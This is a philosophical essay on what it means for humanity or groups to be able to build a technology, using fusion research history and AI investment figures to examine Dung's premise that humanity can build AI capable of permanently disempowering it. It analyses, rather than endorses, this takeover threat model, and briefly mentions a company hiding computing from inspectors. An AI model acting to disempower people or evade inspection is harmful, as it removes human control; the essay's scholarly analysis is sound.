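Pinkert's conditions fit a few people around a heavy rock, who can all see that everyone has to lift, but not a mob that can enter the Capitol in many ways. Collins finds it strange that a group should have an ability only when there is one obvious way to use it, because the variety of ways is part of her reason for speaking of group abilities at all. Pinkert does allow that a group that can't act yet may be able to take a first step that puts it in a position to act, provided the relevant members believe the step will do so.

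Even with this addition, his requirement about beliefs seems too strict for research. Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, describes people who rescue a drowning crew one at a time. At each stage they can see only how to save the next person, and at the start none of them believes that they can save everybody. Yet they do, and they would have done so in a range of similar situations. In another version they act on hope alone. It seems that they had the ability to save the whole crew from the beginning. Researchers often start in the same position, knowing which experiment to do next but not how to get to the finished machine.

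Wringe also points out that if a group's obligations depended on such beliefs, people could reduce those obligations by spreading pessimism. Likewise, if abilities depended on such beliefs, an eminent engineer who wrongly persuaded her colleagues that no seal could last fifty years would make humanity unable to build the machine, when she had only discouraged people from trying.

Schwenkenbecher's condition that members could "in principle" combine their acts is easier to meet. It has a surprising implication for a case in Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015), where a cattle farm will close if fewer than 60% of its regular customers place orders this month. Some customers fall ill, some travel, others receive meat as a gift, and the farm closes. Lawford-Smith treats this as a fluke. As Albertzart reports, Schwenkenbecher thinks the customers were able to close the farm, since they could in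 principle have stayed away on purpose. The two views are compatible, because people may have an ability even if an accident doesn't prove that they do.

Collins disagrees with Schwenkenbecher and compares some group abilities to falling asleep, which people can do, but not deliberately. For example, a standard price might emerge only if buyers and sellers attend to their own interests and ignore the overall result. This matters little for fusion plants, which people can build on purpose. The phrase "in principle" is a greater difficulty for claims about capability. If eight billion people count as able to combine their acts merely because nothing in human nature rules it out, the condition excludes almost nothing.

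Aas argues that even strangers can try to do something as a group. A swimmer is drowning, and the people on the beach can reach her only by forming a human chain. Each intends to help if the others will, and they start talking frantically about how to do it, but they run out of time. It is natural to say that they tried to save her. Each knew that the current was too strong for one person, so each tried only to help, and it was the group that tried to save her. If they had succeeded through these efforts, they would clearly have had the ability to save her. Aas even concludes that such a group is an agent, because whatever can act is an agent.

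On this account, a group that has not yet organised itself can have an ability, as long as its members' readiness to act would probably lead to success. Beachgoers who share no language lack the ability because they can't arrange the chain. Collins objects that shoppers who standardise the price of milk are not trying to do so, individually or together. She also thinks that if a group's trying is nothing more than its members' trying, there is little reason to mention the group. Her last objection is that the account's conditional structure leads to the familiar problem of abilities that appear or vanish when someone tries to use them. She rejects her own 2019 definition for the same reason. Her new definition has no explicit "if", but a pattern of behaviour secures an outcome only if people carry it out, so she may not have removed the conditional entirely.

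Lawford-Smith's 2012 account is about organised groups. In one example, four men, Kewa, Tom, Mark and Jonno, run a furniture removal company, which can lift a piano because each of them can take a share of the weight. A group can have an ability because of what its members can do, but members don't gain an ability because the group has it. Germany was able to beat England at the 2010 World Cup because of what its players could do, but this did not make Bastian Schweinsteiger able to beat England. A group also doesn't have every ability that one of its members has. Kewa can do a triple somersault, but Lawford-Smith sees no reason to say that the company can.

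Lawford-Smith later argued that it makes little sense to talk about the abilities of groups with no organisation. To find out whether "university students" can protest, we would ask whether they would probably succeed if they tried, but it is hard to say what would count as their trying. She considers a different test, in which a group can do something if it would do it in a high proportion of possible situations similar to the actual one. Some groups of strangers might pass this test. The philosopher Virginia Held imagined five people in a subway car who do nothing for five minutes while one passenger kills another, although any two of them could very probably have stopped him. In a society where everyone was ready to step in, such strangers would reliably act together. Lawford-Smith prefers to describe this as responsiveness in each individual, and notes that it works only when people share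 an aim and can see what each of them should do.

Reliable production would also be a poor test of what humanity can build. It measures how often a group would in fact produce something, so if no firm wanted to sell a washing machine that lasts fifty years, the test would imply that nobody could make one.

Wringe thinks that Lawford-Smith has overlooked an ordinary sense of "can". Suppose a boat is sinking near land. The crew could bring it in if the passengers who can swim jumped out, but the swimmers have no time to set up a way of deciding together. If they all stay aboard and the other passengers drown, the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying that they could not have kept the boat afloat. They could have done it together, although no one swimmer could have done it alone. Such a statement can be true even of people who aren't cooperating. In May 2017 it might have been true that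 Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led opposing parties, could make the British general election close, but nobody would infer that they formed a joint agent.

### Abilities that someone can choose to use

Albertzart accepts that people can do things together that they can't do alone, but objects to saying that the ability belongs to the crowd. An ability is a power that its owner can choose to exercise, and a crowd with no way of making choices has no such power. It would be circular to reply that the members own and control the ability together, because controlling something together is a joint action, which already requires a joint ability.

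On Albertzart's account, a joint ability is a relation between agents. Hanno and Jane can each dance a pas de deux with partners of a suitable height and weight. When both are fit, each is able to dance one with the other. If Jane breaks her leg, Hanno keeps the general ability but can't dance with her. Once she is able and willing, it is up to Hanno whether to dance. Each ability therefore belongs to a person who can decide to use it, even though using it also depends on somebody else. Miller (2019), in *Joint Abilities, Joint Know-how and Collective Knowledge*, also holds that individuals possess joint abilities, though jointly, and thinks that a good deal of scientific knowledge depends on them.

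According to Albertzart, Miller counts an ability as joint only if none of the individuals could do the thing alone. Albertzart rejects this restriction. Suppose that Adam and Bertrand carry a heavy table together. On days when Adam has slept well and Bertrand has had a big breakfast, either could carry it alone. It would be odd if their joint ability vanished on those days. Similarly, two laboratories can be jointly able to develop a machine even if one of them could have developed it alone.

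The relation holds only where people can perform a joint action, which usually requires a shared goal and some response to one another's intentions. In Albertzart's example, people cross a lawn separately until they have worn a path in it. They had the joint *potential* to damage the lawn but not the joint ability, just as people in a closed room have the potential to raise its carbon dioxide level by breathing out. Collins reaches the opposite conclusion about her forest walkers, who are almost the same case.

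Collins and Albertzart agree about what the walkers did, but they use the word "ability" differently. Collins uses it for outcomes that intentional behaviour explains, while Albertzart uses it for what an agent could choose to bring about. Either use is defensible, but a reader needs to know which one a speaker has in mind. When officials say that "we" can end a pandemic, they might mean that enough separate decisions would end it, or that somebody could decide to end it.

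### A very large crowd of bad darts players

Albertzart's main counterexample to Collins reverses the case of the fifty philosophers. Instead of asking whether every player will hit the bull's eye, it asks whether at least one will. Suppose that each player is hopeless and hits it once in a thousand throws. If *n* players throw once each, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that at least one player hits the bull's eye is about 63% with 1,000 players and about 99% with 4,600. Each player can throw a dart, and together their throws robustly secure a hit. Albertzart concludes that Collins and Schwenkenbecher both have to say that the crowd is able to hit the bull's eye, in Schwenkenbecher's case because the players could in principle combine their throws intentionally. But the hit results from the number of throws, not from joint action. An immortal lottery player is almost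 certain to win the jackpot eventually, but this doesn't give her the ability to select the right numbers.

The lottery comparison is a weaker objection than it looks. The immortal player can't select the winning numbers for a particular draw, but it isn't absurd to say that she can win at least once if she never stops playing. Likewise, no member of the crowd can hit the bull's eye at will, but someone who needed a dart there by midnight could sensibly rely on the crowd. Collins can accept that result, and Albertzart admits that intuitions become less clear as the probability rises.

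Philosophers also disagree about control when only one person is throwing. Mandelkern holds that if Susie hit the bull's eye, even with a wild throw, that would show she was able to hit it. Anyone who agrees will not share Albertzart's reaction to the crowd.

Research often resembles the crowd. If a hundred laboratories look for a lasting seal, and each has an independent 3% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one will succeed is about 95%. None of them can count on success, and they may not know about one another. The 95% figure depends on their chances being independent. If all hundred test the same family of rubbers, and no rubber in that family lasts, they will all fail.

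Another difference between discoveries and darts supports Collins. A lucky throw doesn't make the next player any better at darts, but a laboratory that finds the right rubber can write down the recipe so that other chemists can make it whenever they like. Albertzart notes that a bad darts player with infinite time to practise would presumably acquire some skill, while a lottery player would never get better at choosing numbers. A search that keeps its results is more like practising darts than playing the lottery.

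### Being able to create an ability

Albertzart interprets claims about what humanity can do in two ways. Sometimes "we can" refers only to a potential, as with the lawn. At other times it refers to what Vetter calls an iterated ability, an ability to create another ability. For example, someone who can't recite Schiller's "Song of the Bell" may be able to learn it. The new ability can also belong to somebody else, as when a violin teacher enables a pupil to play. Albertzart suggests that well-off people in industrial countries can't act jointly on climate change, but that smaller groups of them could turn the whole group into an organised body that could act.

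On this reading, "humanity can build a fusion plant" might mean that some engineers and officials can create an international agency, which could then build the plant. For Albertzart, the only ability at this stage is the founders' ability to create the agency. If people's readiness to organise would probably lead to a plant, Aas would say that the unorganised group is already able to build one.

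Iterated abilities need a time limit. Albertzart follows Vetter in placing no limit on the number of steps, so medieval monks might have had an iterated ability to build a fusion plant, by founding universities whose graduates would teach other people, and so on for seven centuries. Requiring the plant to be finished by a certain date excludes most such chains. Each step also needs its own probability. If there is a 40% chance that the founders would succeed in creating the agency, and a 50% chance that the agency would then complete a plant by the date, the chance of getting a plant this way is 20%. Someone who hears only that humanity "can" build the plant may easily assume the chance is 50%.

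### When a few firms do the work

Suppose three firms could together build a fusion plant by 2045. One would make the magnets, another the reactor vessel and the third the rest of the plant. Everyone else would only have to avoid interfering.

Collins would say that humanity can build the plant. In her example, two investigative journalists, Anna and Berta, each know of a different government scandal, and together they could bring down the government by revealing both. A third journalist, Carol, knows nothing useful, but the three can still bring down the government as a group because Carol can do her part by staying out of the way. By the same reasoning, humanity can bring it down too, although Collins grants that this may often be pointless to say.

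The claim about humanity therefore adds little to the claim about the firms. A group consisting of the three firms and every dentist in Norway would also be able to build the plant. (Strictly, "humanity" here has to mean those humans who are agents, because a newborn baby can't intentionally stay out of the way.) The larger claim does add that the people who could interfere are also able not to. Officials who could close the firms' laboratories are members of humanity, and their part in the pattern is to refrain, which they can do even if they don't intend to. Dung's requirement that key actors put little effort into prevention plays the same role in his definition as Carol plays in this example.

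Pinkert's conditions give a less definite answer. If only the firms are relevant, they must have one obvious plan, and each must believe that its part is needed. Three firms with two equally promising reactor designs would fail this test, although they might pass through a first step, such as meeting to choose a design. Schwenkenbecher would presumably say yes, because "in principle" excludes so little.

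On Aas's account, the answer depends on whose effort we mean. The firms would succeed if they tried. But humanity as a whole tries only if its members are ready to do their parts, and a farmer who has never heard of the project isn't ready to do one, even though the firms don't need him. For Lawford-Smith, each firm has abilities because it is organised, and the three firms would have them together once they had a common procedure for assigning work, but humanity still would not.

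Albertzart would likewise assign the ability to the firms, which are agents and can act jointly with one another. The rest of us are at most part of a potential. One advantage of this view is that a speaker must say who is able to do what, and with whom. A slightly awkward result is that a hundred people can't have exactly the same joint ability as ninety-nine of them, even if the hundredth contributes nothing, because a relation has a fixed number of places. Albertzart replies that they can still have the same type of ability, which is usually all that matters.

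### What depends on the choice

A forecaster doesn't need to settle most of this, because the chance that the plant would exist by 2045, given the firms' effort and no interference, is the same whether or not humanity has an ability. But the wording can mislead people about that chance. Someone who learns from Albertzart that humanity has "only a potential" may think the plant is unlikely, but a potential can be almost certain to produce its result, as with the darts crowd. Someone who uses Collins's definition may make the opposite mistake and forget that nobody might have any way of starting a pattern that would secure the plant.

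Moral claims need a stricter standard, because whoever says that humanity ought to build the plant, or ought not to, wants somebody to act. Albertzart's insistence on choice seems right here, and Collins herself denies that a group as large as humanity can have obligations, since it can't make decisions. Wringe would disagree, and the example of the swimmers on the sinking boat is a good reason to take that disagreement seriously. But each swimmer can see the water coming in and knows that he has to jump, whereas a person who hears that humanity ought to build a fusion plant learns nothing about what she should do, unless she runs one of the three firms or the ministry that licenses them.

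## Deciding how much effort is enough

Suppose someone says that humanity can build a railway tunnel from London to New York by 2080. If "sufficiently high" effort in Dung's definition only means effort "high enough to produce the tunnel", the claim is trivially true, because there would be a tunnel if people did enough to produce one. The same would be true of a perpetual motion machine, even though no amount of effort could produce one. A slightly better reading is that some amount of effort would produce the tunnel by 2080. This rules out the perpetual motion machine but still allows almost anything that is physically possible by that date, even if it would take half the world's workers.

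Setting no limit on effort doesn't help defend Dung's conclusion. It makes his first premise easier to accept, but it makes his second, that someone will build such AI if humanity can, harder to accept, because the second premise then implies that key actors will make whatever effort it takes. A reader who gave the premises probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 under a modest limit might give them 0.9 and 0.44 with no limit. Either way, the chance that someone builds the AI is about 0.4.

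The first premise is more informative if it includes a ceiling on effort. In this sense, humanity can build a technology by date T if some level of effort, no higher than a stated ceiling, would produce it by T. The claim about the washing machine already had a ceiling of a tenth of the appliance makers' research budgets. The definition allows for effort below the ceiling because the largest effort isn't always the best one. If a laboratory doubles its staff in a month, its experienced chemists may spend the year training newcomers instead of testing rubber. The ceiling also has to specify when the money is spent as well as the total, since spending a billion dollars a year until 2040 is a very different effort from spending the same total in 2039.

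### Where to put the ceiling

The most cautious limit on effort is what key actors spend now. Anyone can look this up without guessing what might persuade those actors to spend more. But under this limit, humanity can't build anything that nobody has started paying for, which removes most of the difference between what humanity can do and what it is already doing.

Current spending can also change very fast. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the American atomic bomb programme grew from little more than theory on paper in late 1942 to 125,310 employees in June 1944. The project spent $893,000 in December 1942 and $111 million in August 1944, about 125 times as much, according to monthly figures from an official history that a reader posted below the article. Anyone who had set the ceiling at December's spending would have concluded that nobody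 could build the bomb by 1945.

Another possible ceiling is the largest effort ever made for a comparable goal. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The costs and shares below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The figure for Apollo's workforce is the commonly cited one and includes contractors.

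| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of US output in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | About 400,000 |

(The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, but the monthly figures put the peak in 1944, when the project spent $939 million, or about 0.4% of American output.)

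An effort within this ceiling is hard to call unrealistic, because people have already made one that large. The ceiling works better as a share of economic output than as a sum of money. Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, but both took the same share of the economy at their peak. A dollar ceiling based on the Manhattan Project would therefore have ruled Apollo out.

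It is hard to decide which goals are comparable. Both projects answered what Americans saw as a threat from an enemy, and each had a single clear goal and one customer, the government, which did not need to make a profit. Energy research has several goals that sometimes conflict, and private companies have to want the result. American spending on it peaked at 0.1% of output. A person assessing a fusion power plant could reasonably choose either 0.1% or 0.4%, and the claim that humanity can build one might be true at one level of spending and false at the other. Spending can also exceed past records. Before 1942, a rule based on precedent would have implied a much lower ceiling on spending for the bomb.

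A third possibility, based on Stemplowska's test of whether some incentive would make people try, is to set the ceiling at the most effort that incentives could draw out. This fits how companies and governments behave, and it works for technologies without precedent. But it depends on which incentives count. If any imaginable reward or threat counts, the only limit is what people have to give; if only likely ones count, setting the ceiling requires forecasting political events. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that every major opportunity to advance fusion research followed some large outside event, and that scientific achievements were never enough alone. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, Congress raised American spending on fusion from about $144 million in 1973 to $815 million in 1977, in 2000 dollars. Anyone estimating in 1972 how much effort incentives could draw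 out would have had to foresee the embargo.

The most generous ceiling is everything an economy could spare. It separates ability from willingness more cleanly than the others, since it doesn't matter whether anybody wants to make the effort. Wellerstein notes that the United States spent about $300 billion on the Second World War, and less than 1% of that on the bomb. By this standard, the government could have spent many times more on it. But nobody has evidence about what a research project on that scale would achieve, and willingness still matters, because what an economy can spare depends partly on what people are prepared to give up. The ceiling is also so high that many capability claims would become nearly as empty as the one about the tunnel.

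For most purposes, the best default ceiling seems to be the largest comparable effort as a share of output, because it allows for much more than business as usual without assuming an unprecedented effort. Giving a probability for more than one ceiling is better still. An engineer might say that the fifty-year washing machine has a 20% chance of existing by 2040 at current spending, a 60% chance if the makers spend a tenth of their research budgets on it, and a 65% chance if they spend half. In this invented example, more money helps a good deal at first and then hardly at all.

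A ceiling on effort should not simply be the builders' estimate of the cost, because even the people who know a project best may not know how much effort will be enough until they have finished. Officials first expected the Manhattan Project to need about $148 million from 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

### Why money is not enough

The engineer's figures level off because some steps must happen in order. Chemists must find a promising rubber before anyone can design a door around it. A ten-year trial of the door takes ten years however many machines it involves. Nobody can test a machine for fifty years before 2040, so the makers would have to rely on tests that age the rubber artificially, and they would first have to learn whether those tests are reliable.

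Money also can't buy knowledge that doesn't exist yet, though it can pay people to try several methods of finding it at once. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know which method of making bomb fuel would work well enough, so they built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. Trying several methods is expensive and helps only if at least one works.

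Skilled people are harder to find than money. Of the 125,310 people the project employed at its peak, Wellerstein puts no more than a couple of thousand at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Most of the others built and ran the plants. About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left every month, and the project replaced them. It could not have replaced a fifth of its nuclear physicists every month at any salary, because there weren't enough nuclear physicists in the world. A claim that humanity could put "ten times the effort" into something may therefore hold for money and concrete but not for the skilled people the result depends on.

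Dung's point that nobody has to aim at the outcome under that description affects how to count effort. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, the vast majority of the workers did not know what the project was for, but their labour was still effort towards a bomb. One man who asked in his job interview what he would be working on was told only that it was secret.

If purpose doesn't decide which work counts, contribution must. This makes effort harder to measure, because almost everything contributes a little. The farmers who fed Oak Ridge contributed to the bomb, but counting all of American agriculture would make the figure useless. A sensible rule is to count only work that would have to increase if people wanted the technology sooner. That includes work on uranium plants but not farming as a whole.

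### The American fusion plan of 1976

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. To get useful power from it, engineers must keep a gas at around a hundred million degrees for long enough. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is unusually useful here because it gives several levels of effort and the date by which each would produce a demonstration reactor, a power station good enough to lead on to commercial ones.

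| Track | Level of effort | Date of the reactor | Cost from 1978 on, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not stated |
| II | New projects wait for funds | Early 2000s | $16.2 billion |
| III | "Aggressive" | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | "Accelerated" | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | "Maximum effective effort" | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

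Track II is slower than Track IV but costs more, because the programme has to pay its staff for many more years. Track V is the fastest and most expensive, because it involves building more large machines side by side, including machines of rival designs.

Even on Track V, where officials would grant every reasonable request immediately, the reactor was fourteen years away because each machine depended on the last. On Track III, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, a ring-shaped machine that holds the hot gas with magnets, would start in 1981. A larger test machine would follow in the mid- to late 1980s, then an experimental reactor that produced net electricity by the early 1990s, and finally the demonstration reactor. The date also depended on what the physicists found. With the same aggressive approach, the reactor would arrive in 1995 in the planners' optimistic case and in 2005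 in their pessimistic case. If the early results were poor, the planners would have to stop and reassess.

None of these tracks was expensive compared with Apollo. Track III would have cost about $1 billion in its most expensive year, less than 0.05% of American GDP in 1978. Track V would have averaged about $1.5 billion a year. If the ceiling is Apollo's 0.4% of GDP, money would not have prevented anyone from building the reactor, and the claim that humanity could build it would have depended on the physics and engineering.

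The government never followed Track III. According to Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, the administration chose a slower pace in 1976, and officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. Congress objected and in 1980 passed a law that set 2000 as the target, but did not provide the money. Rowberg's table of yearly funding adds up to about $11.1 billion for 1978 to 1998 in 2000 dollars, or roughly $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which is about 29% of the cost of Track III. From 1980 on, spending was below even Track II. In 1995, Track III required $1,041 million, and Congress provided the equivalent of about $168 million.

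The total also includes some waste. In February 1986, officials celebrated the completion of a large fusion machine at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California and shut it down the same day to save money. According to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*, nobody ever switched on the machine, which had taken nearly a decade and nearly a billion dollars to build.

As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, a large international machine that the United States left in 1998 and later rejoined, is still under construction in France, and private companies have raised roughly $10 billion. The clearest success has come from a different method at the National Ignition Facility, also at Livermore, which fires lasers at small pellets of fuel. In December 2022 a pellet released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it, and by April 2025 the best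 shot had released about four times as much. The lasers still draw far more energy than they deliver to the pellet, so this is not yet close to a power station.

### Too little money or too hard a problem

ERDA estimated that Track III would produce a reactor in 1998 if it received the specified funding on schedule. Nobody provided the money, so the absence of a reactor doesn't refute the estimate. If a claim doesn't specify the effort required, supporters of a failed technology can always say that it needed more money, however much it received. ERDA deserves credit for writing down its amounts in advance, which at least prevents it from raising them later. But the figures don't show that $15.5 billion would have produced a reactor in 1998.

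Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that wrote the plan, blames the budget. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he compares the plan's funding with what the programme received. He argues that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition, the point at which the fusion reaction keeps itself hot, by 2004 if the government had built a machine that it cancelled in the early 1990s. He may be right, but a sceptic can answer that the machine might have fallen short of expectations, and neither claim can now be tested.

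The best evidence is how the funded steps turned out. If they arrived on time and worked as expected, the later steps probably failed for lack of funds. If they came late or fell short, more money for the later steps might not have been enough. In fusion, the funded steps mostly came late. Congress funded the Princeton machine expecting it to show in the early 1980s that fusion was scientifically feasible, but Rowberg reports that the decisive experiments kept being delayed. By 2000, no large machine of this type had produced more than about 0.6 times as much fusion power as it took to heat the gas. A working power station needs a ratio above ten. The National Ignition Facility is a cleaner case, because the government spent several billion dollars on it and finished it. In 2004, Dean gave the target for igniting a pellet as around 2010, and the facility ignited one about twelve years after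 that.

Forecasts for fusion also moved later while funding stayed about the same. After inflation, American spending fell by only about 7% between 1978 and 1984. In 1976, officials expected a demonstration reactor by 2005 to 2010 at the slower pace. By 1984, the Department of Energy was describing practical fusion power as 40 to 50 years away, or 2024 to 2034. Part of the gap arises because practical power comes some time after a demonstration, and officials may also have expected future budgets to shrink. Still, they had probably learned that the problem was harder than they thought.

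A claim about humanity should count the whole world's effort, not just that of the United States. ERDA estimated that Americans made up about a third of the world effort in 1976, measured in years of work. If that share also applied to money and lasted until 1998, the world spent around $14 billion in 1978 dollars, not far short of the cost of Track III. Rowberg reports that by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes, either each or together, were considerably larger than the American one, which would make the total higher. Nobody had a demonstration reactor, but this is only limited evidence that Track III's spending would have been too little, because the world may have spent that much without following Track III. Several countries built machines of about the same size at about the same time, and none of them built the next one in the sequence.

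Some evidence also supports the budget explanation. Over thirty years, as researchers built larger machines, the fusion power produced rose by a factor of nearly one trillion. We wouldn't expect that if the physics had simply made progress impossible. But the increase started from almost nothing, and Rowberg expected the remaining engineering to be about as hard as the science.

The two explanations are not independent, because disappointing results can lead to lower budgets. Fusion Energy Base, a website about the industry, attributes the 1996 budget cut of about a third both to pressure in Congress for a balanced budget and to the realisation that the leading design would be too expensive with the technology of the time. If sponsors stop paying because the work is going badly, "too little effort" describes what happened but doesn't explain it. If Conn is right that outside events mattered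 much more than results, low funding was a more independent cause.

The shortage of money is enough to explain why there was no reactor in 1998, but it gives little reason to think that there would have been one if Congress had paid for Track III. The delays in the funded steps are a reason to doubt it. Anyone who makes a similar claim now could avoid some of this uncertainty by stating what result each early stage of spending should produce. ERDA's planners did this to some extent by scheduling reviews for 1979, 1982 and 1985, at which they would rate the physics and the engineering of each design as good, fair or poor before deciding on the next machine. If a programme received its planned funding for the first five years and was then rated poor, its supporters could not attribute the rating to a lack of money.

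### AI spending beside the earlier projects

It is hard to argue that AI lacks money. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the capital spending that five companies expect in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta, and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI. The total is as much as $828 billion, or $740 billion without SpaceX. The other four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). They spent just over $200 billion in 2024 (Goldman, 2026), the year Dung published his argument.

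The shares in the next table assume that the world produces about $120 trillion a year and the United States a little over $30 trillion. They also assume that the United States produced between a third and two fifths of world output in the 1960s. These are round figures, but no plausible correction would change the comparison much.

| | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | Not estimated |
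| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | About 0.15% |
| Four technology companies, 2025 | About 1.3% | About 0.3% |
| The same four, 2026 | About 2.3% | About 0.6% |
| The four and SpaceX, 2026 | About 2.6% | About 0.7% |

As a share of world output, the five companies' spending in 2026 is between four and five times Apollo's in its peak year. Adjusted for inflation, it is also more than four times the total cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, assuming prices have risen by about half since 2008.

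These figures include spending that is not aimed at more capable AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and SpaceX builds rockets. Many of the new data centres will run existing AI systems for customers, which helps to develop better ones only indirectly, by bringing in revenue and providing computers that engineers can later use for training. The Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said even $220 billion would not provide enough capacity for 2026, but he was talking about customers' demand. The totals also leave out researchers' salaries, Chinese companies and most government spending. The true figure for the effort to build more capable AI could be higher or lower, but it is hard to see how it could be as low as Apollo's share.

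Two of the four ceilings, current spending and the largest comparable effort, therefore work badly for AI. Current spending changes too fast to be a useful ceiling. In February 2026, the four companies planned to spend more than $630 billion that year (Fortune, 2026), and by October their plans had reached $740 billion. A ceiling based on what they spent in 2024 would now be too low by a factor of more than three. The largest comparable effort fails as a ceiling because AI has passed the earlier projects and is now the largest effort itself.

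The amount of money that incentives could draw out is more informative, and there are some signs that it is limited. Four of the five companies spent more on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, so they may have to borrow more or raise money from investors. In one day at the end of October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about this spending. But several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, and governments could add to it. The United States alone is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

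A reasonable ceiling for Dung's first premise might be 1% of world output in any one year, or about $1.2 trillion at present. That is somewhat above the 2026 figure and well below what governments have spent in major wars. The premise would then state that some level of effort, never above 1% of world output a year, would produce by 2100 AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity. Judging how likely that is requires forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Even with that much money, researchers could fail to find a necessary idea, as they could in fusion. AI differs from fusion in that AI systems may do some of the research themselves, as Dung expects, in which case spending on computers would also make skilled labour less scarce.

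With that ceiling, someone who rejects the premise can't just object that the effort would cost too much, and has to explain what it would fail to discover or build. If companies keep spending at close to this rate for decades and the AI that Dung describes does not appear, the premise's defenders will not be able to say, as Dean could about fusion, that nobody paid for the attempt.

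## Deciding how much resistance to allow for

A ceiling on building effort addresses only half of Dung's definition, which also requires key actors to put a "sufficiently low" level of effort into stopping the technology. The definition needs this second condition because humanity includes the people who would try to stop a technology, such as those who sue to block a fusion plant, as well as those who would build it.

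The clause covers only the building of the AI. Dung's first premise also requires that the AI be capable of disempowering humanity, and people would presumably resist disempowerment as strongly as they could. A reader who assumed low resistance to both would accept the premise far too easily, because an AI would need little capability to disempower people who didn't resist.

"Sufficiently low" resistance is easier to interpret than "sufficiently high" effort, because resistance can't fall below zero, whereas effort has no natural maximum. The most generous interpretation is therefore that nobody resists. This assumption is definite, though speakers don't always have it in mind.

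### Three levels of resistance

Suppose that the three firms from the earlier example want to finish their fusion plant by 2045, within an agreed budget. If nobody resists, 80 of every hundred projects like theirs would finish in time, so the chance that humanity can build the plant by 2045 is 80%. If resistance stays at its present level, the chance falls to 45%, because local groups appeal against the licences for such plants and delay them. If the firms have to succeed whatever everyone else does, the chance is zero, because the ministry could refuse a licence. (These figures are invented.) Engineers who agree about every detail of the reactor could therefore give different answers because they allow for different amounts of resistance.

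Assuming no resistance best isolates the technical question, but we then have to decide what counts as resistance. A planning law that protects newts delays fusion plants as well as supermarkets and roads. If we assumed away every rule that slowed the firms down, we would be describing a different society. It seems better to remove only effort aimed at stopping this technology, and to treat ordinary law as part of the circumstances. This makes the definition slightly lopsided, because effort that helps build the technology counts whatever its aim, but it fits Dung's wording, which mentions only effort devoted to stopping the creation of the AI.

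Resistance depends partly on whether anyone is trying to build the technology, so holding it at its present level, though it sounds more realistic, can understate what a serious attempt would face. Nobody campaigns against a reactor that nobody has proposed, and a state that would close any laboratory working on a certain weapon spends almost nothing on doing so while there are none to close. Anyone who holds resistance fixed should therefore fix how opponents would respond to a serious attempt, not how much they are doing today.

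Requiring the builders to succeed whatever anyone else does is much stricter, and it makes sense only if the speaker says who the builders are. If they are all of humanity, there is no one else to resist them. If they are the leading AI companies, Dung's first premise becomes much harder to accept, because governments could close those companies. His second premise would then add less to the argument, since the first would already imply that no ban could stop the builders.

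For most purposes, it seems best to give the probability assuming no resistance and say separately who could stop the technology. A tool that game theorists developed for voting makes it easier to identify them.

### What a coalition can force

An effectivity function lists, for every coalition, the results its members can guarantee by acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) credits the idea to Moulin and Peleg, who used it in 1982 to study voting in committees. The entry's main example is the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes, so the three largest countries could pass it whatever the others did. France and Belgium could not pass a proposal alone,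 but they could block one, because the other four countries had only eleven votes.

Luxembourg's vote made no difference to whether the Commission's proposals passed. They needed twelve votes, and every other country had an even number, so the others could never have exactly eleven. Proposals that did not come from the Commission also needed the support of at least four countries, so Luxembourg could decide the outcome, for instance by joining the three largest.

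In general, each actor chooses an action, and all the actions together determine the outcome. A coalition can force a result if its members have some combination of actions that produces it whatever everyone else does. Write *G* for the coalition, *R* for the rest, *s* for the actions that each side chooses and *o* for the resulting outcome. If *X* is a set of outcomes, and *E*(*G*) contains all the sets that *G* can force, then

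*X* ∈ *E*(*G*) if and only if there is some *s*<sub>G</sub> such that, for every *s*<sub>R</sub>, *o*(*s*<sub>G</sub>, *s*<sub>R</sub>) is in *X*.

The order of "some" and "every" matters because the coalition needs one plan that works against everything the others might do. Suppose a company can hide a computing centre at either of two sites, and inspectors have time to search only one. The company could avoid the search if it knew which site the inspectors would choose, and the inspectors could find the centre if they knew where it was. Neither side has a plan that works without such knowledge, so neither can force the result it wants.

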